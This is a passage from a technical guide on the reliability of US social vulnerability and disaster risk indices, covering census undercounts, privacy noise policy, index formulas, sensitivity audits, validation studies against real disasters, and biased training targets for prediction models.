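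The SVI's themes also differ in reliability. The household characteristics theme, which covers age, disability, single parents and language, had low reliability in 39% of tracts, compared with 32% for housing and transportation and 9% for minority status. Removing race from the SVI, as the Wisconsin institute demanded, would therefore remove its most precisely measured theme, though precise measurement does not make an indicator appropriate.

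### Reducing the error

Analysts can reduce sampling error by merging neighbouring tracts, and Spielman and Folch published an algorithm that does this automatically. If tracts A and B have equal populations, the merged area has a poverty rate of 23.5% and a margin of about 5.7 points instead of 8 points. But 23.5% is below the county's cut-off, so tract B loses its cooling centre.

Smoothing keeps the tracts separate and pulls each uncertain estimate towards other estimates, and the choice of those other estimates matters. When Donegan and colleagues pulled Milwaukee's health insurance figures towards the county average, every majority-Black and majority-Hispanic tract in the inner city came out better insured than the survey had found, so a routine statistical correction would have hidden a real disadvantage. They avoided this pattern by pulling each estimate towards those of neighbouring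 tracts. This removed about a third of the variance in insurance coverage, which shows how much of the original variation was noise.

Smoothing figures across neighbouring areas can also mislead. Donegan and colleagues warn against treating a majority-Native American county as similar to the majority-white counties around it just because they share a border. An analyst who smooths the data should map the changes to see which communities they affect.

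### People the census missed

The margin of error accounts for chance variation in who is sampled, but not for the bias that arises when some people have no chance of being sampled. A larger sample cannot correct that kind of bias, as the Census Bureau (2021) points out in a handbook on the ACS.

To find out whom the 2020 census had missed, the Bureau ran a separate Post-Enumeration Survey and matched its respondents to the census records. The total was close to correct, with a shortfall of 0.24% that could have been chance. The Census Bureau (2022) reported these errors for particular groups:

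| Group | Net error in the 2020 count |
|---|---|
| Native Americans living on reservations | 5.64% too few |
| Hispanic residents | 4.99% too few |
| Black residents | 3.30% too few |
| Children under five | 2.79% too few |
| Renters | 1.48% too few |
| Homeowners | 0.43% too many |
| Non-Hispanic white residents | 1.64% too many |
| Asian residents | 2.62% too many |

These are mostly the groups a vulnerability index is supposed to find. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) concludes that the gap between undercounted and overcounted groups widened after 2010. The undercount figure for young children may also be too low, because a second estimate, based on birth and death records, was 5.4%.

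The errors carry over into the ACS because the Bureau adjusts it to match population estimates that contain them. In a tract with 2,000 Hispanic and 2,000 non-Hispanic white residents, the national error rates would produce counts of 1,900 and 2,033. The Hispanic share would fall from 50% to 48.3%, which would hardly affect a ranking. But a planner using the counts to decide how many shelter beds or vaccine doses to provide would miss 100 Hispanic residents.

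The national rates may not hold in a particular tract. The survey measured errors for the nation and states, and GAO's *2020 Census Coverage Errors and Challenges Inform 2030 Plans* (2024) lists 14 states with significant errors. A block of subdivided houses where several families share an address could have an undercount far larger than 5%, and no published table would show it.

### Privacy noise and the order against it

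If only one Samoan family lives in a tract, a table of income by ethnicity reveals that family's income. To prevent such disclosures, the Census Bureau added random amounts to the 2020 census data or subtracted them, as its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains. Adding or subtracting five people makes little difference to a tract of 4,000, but it could double a group of five or erase it. The noise therefore matters most for small counts, such as the number of residents on a few blocks beside a creek. It has little direct effect on recent SVI editions, which use ACS estimates instead of census counts.

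On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned such noise. Under its order, the preferred method is coarsening (rounding figures or publishing them for broader categories and larger areas), and suppression (leaving figures out) is a last resort. The department gave no reason for the change in the order, but the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) reports that Bureau officials have since said noise erodes trust because advanced methods are hard to explain.

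That complaint is fair, but coarser data can omit details that planners need. If the Bureau published poverty rates only in ten-point bands, tracts A and B would both be listed as "20–29%", and a county could not apply a 25% cut-off. If the Bureau combined Vietnamese, Korean and Tagalog speakers into one category, a planner could not tell which language to use for the flood warnings.

Nobody outside the Bureau knows yet how much detail the published data will lose. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that many data experts told NPR the order makes it harder, if not impossible, to publish useful figures on local areas and small populations. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that Bureau leaders said at a conference in August that they were not discontinuing any data products. Both could be right, since the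 Bureau could keep a table but publish fewer rows in it. The ACS also relies on older methods that the order might cover, including swapping, in which the Bureau exchanges records between households in different places. *New Commerce Dept. Order on Disclosure Avoidance* (2026), a post in the ACS users' forum, lists these methods.

The order has delayed the ACS indefinitely, according to the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026). Analysts may have to use the 2020–2024 estimates for longer than they planned.

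### Reading a tract's average as a fact about its households

Even a perfectly accurate tract figure can mislead. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from an average for their group. A hypothetical flood shows how far wrong it can go. Each of these tracts has 1,000 households:

| | Owners who got aid | Renters who got aid | All households that got aid |
|---|---|---|---|
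| Tract C | 240 of 600 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 28% |
| Tract D | 240 of 400 (60%) | 120 of 600 (20%) | 36% |

48% of owners received aid, compared with only 16% of renters. Tract D received more aid because the water was deeper there, but it also has more renters, so an analyst with only tract figures might wrongly conclude that the aid programme serves renters well.

Razzaghi Asl, Drakes and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in real data. In *The influence of scale in modeling social vulnerability and disaster assistance*, they examined federal aid after Hurricane Harvey by household and by tract. Income and disability predicted aid at both levels, but housing factors that mattered at the household level had weaker or reversed effects at the tract level. A study of aid to renters that used only tract data could therefore have gotten the direction of the effect wrong.

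### When the boundaries change the answer

Results can also depend on where the tract boundaries fall, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose a square town has four neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each, with poverty rates of 40% in the two on the west side and 10% in the two on the east side. The town is divided into two tracts, and a tract qualifies for help if its poverty rate is above 25%. If the boundary separates west from east, the western tract has 40% poverty and qualifies. If it separates north from south, both tracts have exactly 25% and neither qualifies, although the town still has 1,000 poor residents.

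Kate Nelson's *Where scale matters for social vulnerability indices* (2025) compares 32 versions of a vulnerability index across the United States, using areas of different sizes and ranking them within different regions. In comparisons for 2019 to 2021, an area's vulnerability label switched nearly 22% of the time. At least half of all block groups switched labels at least once, and scores varied most in rural and tribal areas.

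Block groups have fewer interviews than tracts, so switching to them would widen the margins of error. Switching to larger areas has a drawback too. In a simulation led by Jonathan Lewis, which a co-author summarises in *New Publication in Environmental Research*, models using the SVI lost precision with coarser areas, such as counties instead of tracts.

The Census Bureau redraws many tracts after each ten-year census, sometimes without changing their numbers. Suppose it splits a growing tract with 25% poverty into two tracts of equal population, one with 38% poverty and the other with 12%. If the second keeps the old tract number, a chart of poverty for that tract number will show a fall from 25% to 12%, even though nobody's income has changed. The 2018 and 2020 editions of the SVI use boundaries from before and after such a redrawing, so their tracts do not always match.

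### Old, missing and corrected files

The newest SVI, the 2022 edition, uses ACS answers from 2018 to 2022. By December 2026 those answers are between four and nearly nine years old. For Lahaina, Hawaii, which burned in August 2023, they all predate the fire.

Using an older edition of the SVI can change which places rank as most vulnerable. In a white paper, the CDC (2024) compared two years of SVI data to see how much a community's rank normally varies and whether the choice of edition affects which communities count as most vulnerable. An analyst can make the same comparison locally if the tract boundaries match.

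Files can also become unavailable. The SVI disappeared from the CDC's website on January 31, 2025, along with other health data, according to Bloomberg Law's *CDC Information, Datasets Disappear From Agency’s Websites* (2025). It was restored under the court order that mySidewalk describes and was still on the agency's site in August 2026. Within a week of the removal, researchers at Drexel University deposited a substitute, *CDC Social Vulnerability Index across time and space* (2025). It contains yearly scores for 2012 to 2021, calculated with findSVI, free software that can also process newer ACS data.

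A downloaded copy stays available if the agency removes the data, but it also keeps any errors the agency later corrects. From October 27 to December 22, 2022, the 2020 edition ranked tracts on housing costs by the number of households with high costs instead of the percentage, which also affected the overall ranks. Suppose 900 of 3,000 households (30%) in one tract had high housing costs, and 400 of 800 (50%) in another. The second tract should rank higher on this measure, but the faulty file would rank the first higher. Anyone who downloaded the data in those eight weeks and never replaced the file still has the wrong ranks.

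Until December 11, 2024, CDC/ATSDR calculated the 2022 edition's margin of error for crowded homes using all housing units as the base instead of only occupied ones. The mistake did not affect the ranks. But it would tend to make the margins too small in tracts with many empty homes, such as beach resorts, and so give analysts who checked the margins false confidence in the figures.

When FEMA moved the National Risk Index to its new web tool on December 15, 2025, it changed the social component. It also revised its methods for inland flooding, tsunamis, landslides and volcanic activity, and its estimates of how often wildfires, heat waves and several other hazards occur (FEMA, 2025). A tract's risk may therefore seem to have jumped between the old file and the new one when only the calculation changed.

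### Checks to run

Jurjevich, Griffin and colleagues (2018), in *Navigating Statistical Uncertainty*, advise planners to report margins of error, to say so when they leave them out, and to run a statistical test whenever they compare two ACS estimates. A common rule of thumb is that an estimate is unreliable if its standard error is more than 40% of the estimate. This rule is too strict for small percentages. For example, an estimated unemployment rate of 2% with a margin of error of 2 points fails it, although unemployment in that tract is plainly low. When a decision depends on a cut-off, the estimate's distance from the cut-off is more informative than this ratio.

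| Check | How a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Compare each estimate near a cut-off with its margin of error | The cut-off lies inside the margin |
| Rank the tracts again many times with random survey error | Selected tracts often drop out |
| Compare margins between rich and poor, urban and rural, and majority-white and other tracts | One group has consistently wider margins |
| Compare population figures with school rolls or water connections | The schools have more children than the census counted |
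| Match tract codes and boundary maps across all files | Some codes have no partner, or a tract's population suddenly halves |
| Repeat the analysis with block groups or merged tracts | The list of priority areas changes |
| Recalculate one indicator from the original ACS table | Ranks follow the size of the tract, or poor tracts rank as well-off |
| Compare the saved file with the agency's current one and its list of corrections | The same edition has different values |

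Tracts A and B fail the first of these checks. Before funding a cooling centre in only one of them, the county could look at how many children in each receive free school meals, or ask local clinics about heat illness.

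## Building a vulnerability index and testing it

A vulnerability index combines several indicators into one number for each tract, so that a planner with money for ten shelters can start with the highest-ranked tracts. Poverty is a percentage and expected flood damage is in dollars, so whoever builds the index has to choose how to put them on a common scale and how to combine them. Those choices can change which tracts rank highest even when every figure is correct.

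### Three formulas

For the SVI, CDC/ATSDR sorts the tracts on each indicator from least to most vulnerable and turns each tract's position into a percentile rank:

rank = (position − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the number of tracts. For example, the tract in position 76 out of 101 gets 0.75. The agencies add up each tract's 16 ranks and apply the same formula to the totals to get the overall rank.

SoVI starts with z-scores, which measure how far a tract is from the average:

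z = (value − average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical distance from the average, so a tract with a z-score of 2 is unusually high. The next step is principal component analysis, the type of factor analysis that SoVI uses, which turns the indicators into a smaller number of weighted sums called components. The analyst keeps each component that captures more variation than a single indicator would, and rotates the components mathematically so that each depends mainly on a few indicators and is easier to name. The index is the sum of a tract's scores on them:

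SoVI = component 1 + component 2 + … + component k

*How Valid Are Social Vulnerability Models?* (Rufat, Tate and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to 3,947 tracts in New York and New Jersey. It reduced 27 indicators to eight components, which captured 71% of the variation. The largest component captured 27.8% and combined income, education, poverty and unemployment. The smallest captured 3.7% and was mostly median rent. Both had equal weight in the total, so rent counted as much as the other four indicators combined. The components also depend on the data and may differ for another region or year. Two studies that use SoVI may therefore measure somewhat different things.

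FEMA's NRI multiplies instead of adding:

risk = expected annual loss × f(social vulnerability / community resilience)

The function f converts the ratio into a multiplier. Expected annual loss is the value exposed to a hazard, times how often the hazard occurs in a year, times the share of that value the hazard usually destroys. Community resilience comes from a separate set of 49 indicators.

Suppose a flood hits two tracts once every 50 years and destroys 20% of the value of their buildings. The buildings are worth $500 million in one tract and $100 million in the other, so the expected annual losses are $2 million and $400,000. Even if the poorer tract has a social vulnerability multiplier of 1.5 and the richer one 0.8, the richer tract's adjusted loss is still higher, at $1.6 million against $600,000. Social vulnerability can only scale the dollar loss up or down, so expensive property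 tends to dominate the result. According to GAO, FEMA also bases the flood loss rate on a single-family house on a concrete slab that would cost $250,000 to replace, which does not represent a mobile home well.

### Five tracts in two different orders

Consider a county with five tracts, unrelated to the lettered tracts in earlier examples, and an index with only two indicators:

| Tract | Poverty | Limited English | Sum of percentile ranks | Sum of z-scores |
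|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 1.25 | **1.39** |
| B | 30% | 9% | **1.75** | 1.18 |
| C | 28% | 8% | 1.25 | 0.64 |
| D | 26% | 6% | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| E | 10% | 2% | 0 | −2.91 |

Percentile ranks put B first because it has the highest share of residents with limited English (rank 1) and the second-highest poverty rate (rank 0.75). A's poverty rate is twice B's, but A is only one position higher on poverty and would get the same rank if its rate were 31%. A ties with C overall, although fewer than half as many residents are poor in C.

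Z-scores put A first because they reflect the size of the gap. A's poverty rate is 1.80 standard deviations above the average, which outweighs its language figure, 0.41 below. SoVI's method would also put A first, because with only these two indicators it keeps a single component, the sum of the z-scores multiplied by a constant.

A third common method rescales each indicator so that the lowest tract gets 0 and the highest gets 1, while keeping the relative distances between tracts. On that scale, A scores 1.43 and B scores 1.40, which is almost a tie.

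Z-scores are better at recognising extreme hardship, but they also give more weight to misleading extreme values. If A is full of students, or if its 60% is partly survey error, percentile ranks reduce the effect on the index. The choice between A and B also depends on what the county will provide. A is the better choice for cash grants and B for interpreters, though in either case the county would do better to use the relevant indicator alone.

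### An audit of California's tool

A sensitivity analysis rebuilds an index under other reasonable choices to see how much the results change. The most thorough example concerns CalEnviroScreen, which California uses to find tracts burdened by pollution and disadvantage. Although it is an environmental tool rather than a disaster index, it is built similarly to the SVI, and some of the money allocated with it goes to wildfire protection. The state designates the top quarter of tracts, home to about 10 million people, as disadvantaged and sets aside a quarter of its revenue from selling greenhouse gas permits for these tracts.

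CalEnviroScreen converts 21 indicators into percentile ranks and averages them into two scores, one for pollution and one for population characteristics. It then multiplies the two scores. *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the state's designations exactly, then replaced percentile ranks with z-scores, replaced multiplication with averaging, and added health indicators such as cancer and kidney disease.

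Across the combinations of these choices, 16.1% of all tracts could change status, although only 25% are designated. Switching to z-scores alone changed the status of 5.3%. A tract at the cut-off could move by 44 percentile ranks, compared with 18 for a tract at the 95th percentile. Tracts at the top of the list are therefore fairly secure, but which tracts near the cut-off are designated depends heavily on the formula.

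Multiplying the scores accounts for some of this, because it favours places with two moderate problems over places with one severe problem. A tract that scores 9.2 on pollution and 4.3 on population has a product of 39.6 and misses the cut-off, while one that scores 6.5 and 6.1 has a product of 39.7 and qualifies. If the state added the scores instead, the first tract would rank higher, with 13.5 to the second's 12.6.

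Equal weights also do not give the indicators equal influence. Huynh and colleagues measured how accurately single indicators predict which tracts the state designates, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Education levels scored 0.91 and pesticide exposure 0.52. Education is correlated with many of the other indicators, which reinforce it. Pesticide exposure is correlated with few, so the index gives little help to a farm town whose main problem is pesticides.

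The audit estimated the effect of designation on funding by comparing tracts just above the cut-off with tracts just below it, which should be similar apart from their status. Designation raised funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). That amounts to $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts, or about $1 million each. Another 400 tracts would have qualified under the audit's alternative version, and they would have received an estimated $632 million more. The evidence is strongest for tracts near the cut-off, and the totals assume that designation had a similar effect on tracts far above it.

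Different versions also favoured different groups. The alternative version designated more tracts with many poor people of colour, but fewer people of colour overall. Adding cancer and kidney disease to the health data would disadvantage tracts with large Black populations, even though it seems an obvious improvement. Each new indicator reduces the weight given to low birthweight, which is one of the three existing health indicators and affects Black infants especially often.

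The tool measures respiratory health by emergency-room visits for asthma, which misses people who rarely go to emergency rooms or who have other lung diseases. When the audit used survey data on chronic lung disease instead, more immigrant areas qualified, meaning tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad.

Someone designing an index could choose its formula to favour a particular group. Huynh and colleagues searched over weights, scales and health indicators and found that they could raise the number of designated tracts in one party's districts by 39% or lower it by 34%. They did not accuse California of manipulating its index. They could run the search only because the state publishes its methods and data, so manipulation would be harder to detect if an agency kept its formula secret.

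California had already adopted one remedy in 2022, when it honoured designations from both the current and the previous version of the tool. This kept 307 tracts on the list and cut the index's sensitivity by 40.7%. Honouring the audit's alternative version as well would cut sensitivity by 71.0% in total and make the list about 10% longer. Some of this improvement is automatic, since a tract with two or three ways to qualify is less likely to lose its place when one formula changes. The lower sensitivity doesn't show that the extra tracts are needier, and if the budget stays the same, each tract gets less money.

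The audit also suggests tiered funding or a lottery weighted by score and uncertainty, either of which would make small score differences matter less. It recommends an outside committee that includes local community leaders, because better statistics cannot settle which group should gain when another loses.

### What FEMA did not test

FEMA has published no comparable analysis of the NRI. In September 2026 GAO found that the agency had not used sensitivity analyses consistently, either to check the index's structure or to assess major changes to it. Members of the public had complained that weighting the social indicators equally could hide the communities most at risk. FEMA officials replied that the calculation, which centers on expected annual loss, already accounts for the relative influence of its parts, but they did not explain why they had never tested that structure.

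The most important untested change came in late 2025, when FEMA replaced the SVI with the Census Bureau's Community Resilience Estimates. For its previous choice of social data, in 2022, FEMA ran a sensitivity analysis, and a working group judged the same Census Bureau product unsuitable because it did not reflect how impacts differ among communities. The group also worried that errors in the data and models could make vulnerable communities look less vulnerable and less vulnerable communities look more so. FEMA officials told GAO that they adopted the product in 2025 to align better with the administration's priorities while still complying with the law, and that an internal evaluation had found it suitable.

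FEMA compared the old and new vulnerability ratings and found that more than half of counties had a different rating after the switch. It did not check how the switch affected the overall risk scores, which may have changed much less because they depend mostly on dollar losses.

GAO recommended that FEMA run sensitivity analyses for significant changes to the NRI and publish the results. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, refused. It said it had already done such an analysis for the 2025 change and needed no more because the NRI was now part of another tool, with no ongoing updates planned. GAO replied that comparing ratings is not a sensitivity analysis, and that the index must meet federal standards for information quality wherever users find it.

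GAO has the better argument. Without future updates, the untested version will stay in use for longer, which makes the test more useful. FEMA also uses the NRI to meet a 2022 law on Community Disaster Resilience Zones, which are high-risk tracts that the government designates as priorities. Until FEMA publishes an analysis, a state can do a rough one by calculating the risk scores with both sources of social data and comparing which tracts score highest.

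### Whether high scores predict harm

An index can be stable and still be wrong, because a tract that every reasonable formula ranks as most vulnerable may recover quickly from the next flood. Researchers validate an index by comparing its scores with what happened in real disasters, but *A systematic scoping review of the Social Vulnerability Index* (Painter et al., 2024) found that 76% of studies applying such an index included no validation. The resilience half of the NRI has the same problem, since *Assessment of community resilience frameworks* (Gu, Dillard and Gerst) notes that there is no clear consensus on how to validate resilience scores.

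*Validating Resilience and Vulnerability Indices in the Context of Natural Disasters* (Bakkensen, Fox-Lent and colleagues, 2017) tested five indices, including SoVI and the SVI, against property losses, deaths and disaster declarations in US counties, controlling for hazard severity, frequency and exposure. Both SoVI and the SVI were significantly related to property loss, and SoVI was also related to disaster declarations. But the link was weak. The SVI model of property damage had a pseudo-R² of 0.083, where 0 means the model explains nothing.

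Rufat and colleagues ran a more detailed test with FEMA records from Hurricane Sandy in New York and New Jersey. They used tracts instead of counties, and divided each outcome by the number of residents, renters or homes, or by local house prices, so that large and rich tracts would not automatically appear worst hit. They also allowed for water depth and for the tendency of neighbouring tracts to have similar results. This table shows whether tracts with higher scores had worse outcomes:

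| Index | Residents who applied for aid | Renters with damaged belongings | Damaged homes | Property loss relative to house prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVI | No clear link | Fewer | Fewer | Less |
| SoVI | More | No clear link | More | No clear link |
| Index with weights chosen by experts | More | More | More | No clear link |

The SVI did worst, and wherever it was clearly linked to an outcome, the link went in the wrong direction. None of the indices explained much. In a simpler test that ignored neighbouring tracts, no index explained more than 14% of the variation in any outcome, even when combined with water depth.

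The SVI failed partly because carless households and large apartment buildings raise the scores of expensive Manhattan tracts with good public transport.

A fourth approach, which sorted tracts into five types instead of giving each a score, did best. All four outcomes differed clearly between the types, and the type with many older people and nursing-home residents had worse results on every outcome. But the type labelled "high vulnerability" was clearly linked only to property loss. The study's lead author had also devised the approach himself.

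Flanagan, Hallisey and colleagues at CDC/ATSDR, who have a stake in the result, objected in a reply, *On the Validity of Validation*, that poor households often lack the time or help to apply for federal aid, so aid records understate their losses. They added that expensive homes tend to be on the shore, where Sandy hit hardest, and that the study had recorded no flooding in 201 New York tracts where FEMA's map showed some.

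The objection about aid records matters because FEMA inspects and records damage only after a household applies, so all four outcomes depend on who applied. An index could do well in this test by identifying people who are good at getting aid. This dependence may explain some of the SVI's negative results, but it doesn't show that the SVI identified the people who needed help. The reply conceded that the index had not identified the most vulnerable populations in this case. It also said that CDC/ATSDR expected to add housing tenure (whether people rent or own) to the index, but the 2022 edition still doesn't include it. Rufat and colleagues responded with a letter subtitled "Validation Must Precede Promotion".

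### The agencies' own assessment

CDC/ATSDR's *A Validity Assessment of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It finds that the SVI works well for recovery and for widespread emergencies such as heat waves, and less well for predicting deaths in sudden disasters. These are its main comparisons with real outcomes:

| Event | Outcome | Result |
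|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Return of mail delivery | Slower in tracts with high socioeconomic vulnerability, even where flooding was moderate |
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | HIV testing rates | Fell more in vulnerable areas, though physical damage mattered more |
| Extreme heat in Georgia | Deaths and emergency visits, by county | For each 10% increase in SVI ranking, deaths rose by 31% and visits by 18% |
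| Air pollution in several states | Emergency visits for asthma | Higher where the SVI was higher, though the strength of the link varied |
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Deaths | No significant link |
| Southeastern tornadoes, 2011 | Deaths | No sign that the SVI made a difference, but few data |

The heat result is strong and plausible, but the claim about recovery has less evidence. CDC/ATSDR report that the SVI performed well in all the recovery scenarios they assessed, but they assessed only two, and one measured HIV testing. They also describe the SVI as "highly predictive of vulnerability in emergency events", which is too strong because two of the six comparisons found no association. They say that both studies with poor results concerned deaths, but this omits the Sandy study by Rufat and colleagues, where the SVI failed to predict aid and damage.

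Some of the other tests in the paper are easy to pass. For example, the agencies count it in the SVI's favour that the index has almost no correlation with a tract's land area, since the two should be unrelated, but a list of random numbers would pass the same test. The paper covers only the editions from 2000 to 2018, before the agencies changed the indicators, so analysts who download the 2022 edition are using a version that the paper did not test. The paper lists a sensitivity analysis among its next steps.

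### New Orleans after Katrina

*Victims of resilience* (2025), a Lehigh University study of 293 tracts in and around New Orleans, provides better evidence on recovery. It tested whether tracts with high SVI scores in 2000 had lost more people by 2010, five years after Katrina, controlling for estimated flood depth. The area's total population fell from just over 1 million to about 812,000 between those years.

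The model predicts that the most vulnerable tract would fare about 36 percentage points worse than the least vulnerable one. But the SVI and flood depth together explained only 20.1% of the differences between tracts, so the score is a weak predictor of how any single neighbourhood fares. In a similar test in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, which the study cites, a model using the SVI and wind speed had a pseudo-R² of only 0.053.

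Flood depth had no significant effect, and the study concludes that social conditions mattered more than physical damage. That conclusion may be too strong, because the researchers had no damage records for tracts and estimated depth from ground elevation and a single high-water level. A poor measure of flood depth can show no significant effect even if flooding was decisive.

A second model explained 82% of the differences, mainly through home ownership and the number of children. It could not have been used as a forecast in 2004, because it relies on changes in these figures between 2000 and 2010, the same decade in which the population changed. Families leaving a tract also directly reduce the number of children there. The result does suggest that home ownership is worth testing as a predictor, using only figures from before the storm.

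The study also found that SVI scores tended to fall where neighbourhoods gentrified as richer residents moved in. Suppose a flood drives 500 poor renters out of a tract and 500 well-paid professionals replace them. The tract's population is back to its earlier level and its SVI score has dropped, but the renters may be living somewhere worse. A planner who treats the lower score as proof that a recovery programme worked would be counting the renters' departure as a success.

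### Why the results differ

Social circumstances affect survival more in some types of disaster than in others. A heat wave covers a whole region for days, and whether someone dies can depend on air conditioning, health and neighbours who check on them. A violent tornado destroys the houses in its path within minutes, whoever lives there. Tornado deaths are also few and concentrated, so even a real social effect would be hard to detect.

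The phase of a disaster matters because money and connections have more time to affect outcomes after the event. This explanation fits the slower recovery of vulnerable tracts in New Orleans.

The outcome used to test a vulnerability index can reverse the result. Property loss in dollars tends to be higher where houses are expensive, aid applications leave out people who need help but don't apply, and population counts don't distinguish newcomers from returning residents. An index that correctly identifies who suffers could therefore fail when tested against all three measures.

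Validation results also depend on the study's method. Rufat and colleagues reviewed 11 earlier validation studies and found that only half controlled for the severity of the hazard and only one for similarity between neighbouring tracts. If poor neighbourhoods also lie on lower ground, a study that ignores water depth will count harm caused by the water as evidence for the index. The sharpest disagreement, over property loss, may be partly due to scale and measurement, since Bakkensen and colleagues compared losses across counties, while the Sandy study compared tracts and divided losses by house prices.

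On this evidence, the SVI is a reasonable starting point for finding places that may struggle with heat or a long recovery. The evidence is too weak to support using it as the only guide to who will be hurt or how much a storm will destroy, and results for one edition or region may not apply to another.

### Testing a local index

An analyst can start by completing the sentence "If you are more vulnerable, then …", as Rufat and colleagues recommend. For a county planning its flood recovery, the ending might be "you will wait longer to move back into your home". The county then needs an outcome that doesn't depend on residents applying for anything, such as the number of weeks until a home's water use returns to normal. It should compare tracts with similar flood depths and use only indicators published before the flood.

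Analysts should also compare the index with a simpler measure. If the share of renters predicts the delay as well as all 16 indicators do, the county can use that share, which is easier to explain to residents and harder to manipulate.

A county without past disaster records can still rebuild its index with several formulas and note which tracts are always, sometimes or never selected. Suppose the county with tracts A to E can fund two of them. B is in the top two whether the analyst uses percentile ranks, z-scores or the 0-to-1 scale. A ranks first under two of these methods and ties with C for second under the third. The county can fund B now and send someone to visit A and C before deciding on the second grant.

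## Choosing what the model should predict

Unlike a vulnerability index, a machine-learning model needs records of past disasters, from which it learns to predict a target such as the number of insurance claims filed in each tract after a flood. Planners usually want to know something else, such as how many families could no longer live in their homes. If only some of those families file claims, the model learns to find the tracts where people file claims.

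A model can predict recorded data well and still predict actual conditions poorly. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) trained models on New York City data about problems such as damaged streets and rats. The model that learned only from residents' complaints predicted later complaints fairly well, with a correlation of 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with the conditions that city inspectors found was only 0.10. A model that also learned from inspections did worse on complaints (0.24) but much better on conditions (0.53), so testing the two models only against complaints would favor the one that was worse at predicting conditions.

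People missing from a record often live in tracts that count as vulnerable on social indicators. A model that uses those indicators as inputs can then learn to predict little damage there.

### Dollar damage and expected annual loss

Suppose a flood hits two tracts, P and Q:

| | Tract P | Tract Q |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 500 | 500 |
| Value of each home | $600,000 | $120,000 |
| Damage as a share of value | 10% | 30% |
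| Loss per home | $60,000 | $36,000 |
| Loss for the whole tract | $30 million | $18 million |

A model ranks P first if it is trained to predict dollar damage, and Q first if it is trained to predict damage as a share of value.

Dollar loss is the right measure for someone who has to pay for the damage, such as an insurer setting aside reserves. It also suits a comparison of two flood walls that cost the same, if the aim is to prevent as much financial loss as possible. The share of a home's value lost comes closer to measuring what the flood did to each household. A family whose home is most of its wealth has lost three times as large a share of that wealth in Q as in P, and a home with 30% damage is more likely to be unfit to live in.

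Share of value, however, does not account for the number of people affected, so a tract of 20 holiday cabins with 40% damage would outrank Q. It also depends on accurate valuations. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, reports that sellers in majority-Black tracts get appraisals below the agreed price twice as often as sellers in majority-white tracts. A low valuation makes the dollar loss too small if an analyst estimates it by multiplying a home's value by a damage rate, and makes the share too large if the analyst divides a known repair bill by the value. A planner who needs shelter beds should count the homes that people cannot live in instead of using either measure.

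Both measures cover only damage to buildings, so they miss a tenant's ruined furniture and lost wages. The official figures also depend on who collects them. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) notes that people gather loss data through on-site inspections and surveys from a car, and that counties differ in their capacity to do this. Damage in places that are hard to reach may go unrecorded.

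Expected annual loss measures the harm from future disasters in dollars, and it has the most influence on scores in FEMA's National Risk Index (NRI). In *The National Risk Index and Racial Equity for Renters*, Emmanuel, Aurand and colleagues (2024) examined what this could mean for renters of colour. They work for the National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC), which is an advocacy group, and for a housing research nonprofit. They compared the share of each racial group's renters living in tracts with NRI scores in the top fifth, first nationally and then within each state.

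Nationally, renters of colour were more likely than white renters to live in the highest-risk fifth of tracts. Within states, the gap between Black, Hispanic and white renters disappeared, and in many states reversed. In Louisiana, 20% of Black renters lived in the state's highest-risk tracts, compared with 28% of white renters. In New Orleans, the figures were 13% and 22%. In Los Angeles, 21% of Hispanic renters lived in California's highest-risk tracts, compared with 39% of white renters. Earlier research had found that hazards in both cities disproportionately affect people of colour, so Emmanuel and colleagues concluded that the state rankings probably miss some of the risk to these renters.

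The researchers attribute this pattern to the index favouring expensive property. Its scores correlated at 0.965 with expected annual loss but only 0.279 with social vulnerability. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it or compare the scores with losses in real disasters. Some of the pattern may also reflect real differences in risk, because white households are overrepresented on scenic coasts and in wooded areas that burn. The researchers suggest using the NRI's loss rate, which divides expected loss by the total value at risk and so resembles the measure that ranks Q first. They did not check whether this would change the demographics of the top-ranked tracts, but an analyst could do so by ranking the tracts both ways.

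The choice of what to predict affects federal priorities. If FEMA had used only National Risk Index scores, Black and Hispanic renters would have been less likely than white renters to live in a tract eligible to become a Community Disaster Resilience Zone. But FEMA also required tracts to count as disadvantaged under a White House screening tool that has since been abolished. In the zones FEMA chose, Black renters were overrepresented compared with white renters.

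### Insurance claims

Claims data are detailed and include dollar amounts, but they cover only people with a policy. Ordinary homeowner's insurance generally excludes floods. Mortgage lenders often require separate flood coverage in high-risk zones, but a retired owner who has paid off the mortgage may drop it. If a landlord insures a rented building, the landlord's claim does not record damage to the tenant's belongings.

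After the central Texas floods of July 2025, 97% of the people who applied for FEMA's aid to individuals had no flood insurance, 70% had no homeowner's insurance, and 68% reported incomes of $60,000 or less, according to Texas Appleseed's *FEMA Applications Stalled for Kerr County Families*. The uninsured share of all flooded households was probably lower, because FEMA aid is for losses that insurance does not cover, so well-insured people have less reason to apply. Even so, a model trained on flood insurance claims from the affected counties would learn almost nothing about these applicants.

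### Approved federal aid

Aid records include uninsured people and cover a great many households. GAO reports that FEMA gave more than $3 billion to 1.2 million individuals and households after Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the 2025 Los Angeles fires and the 2025 Texas floods. But a household has to pass several steps before it appears in the data as approved:

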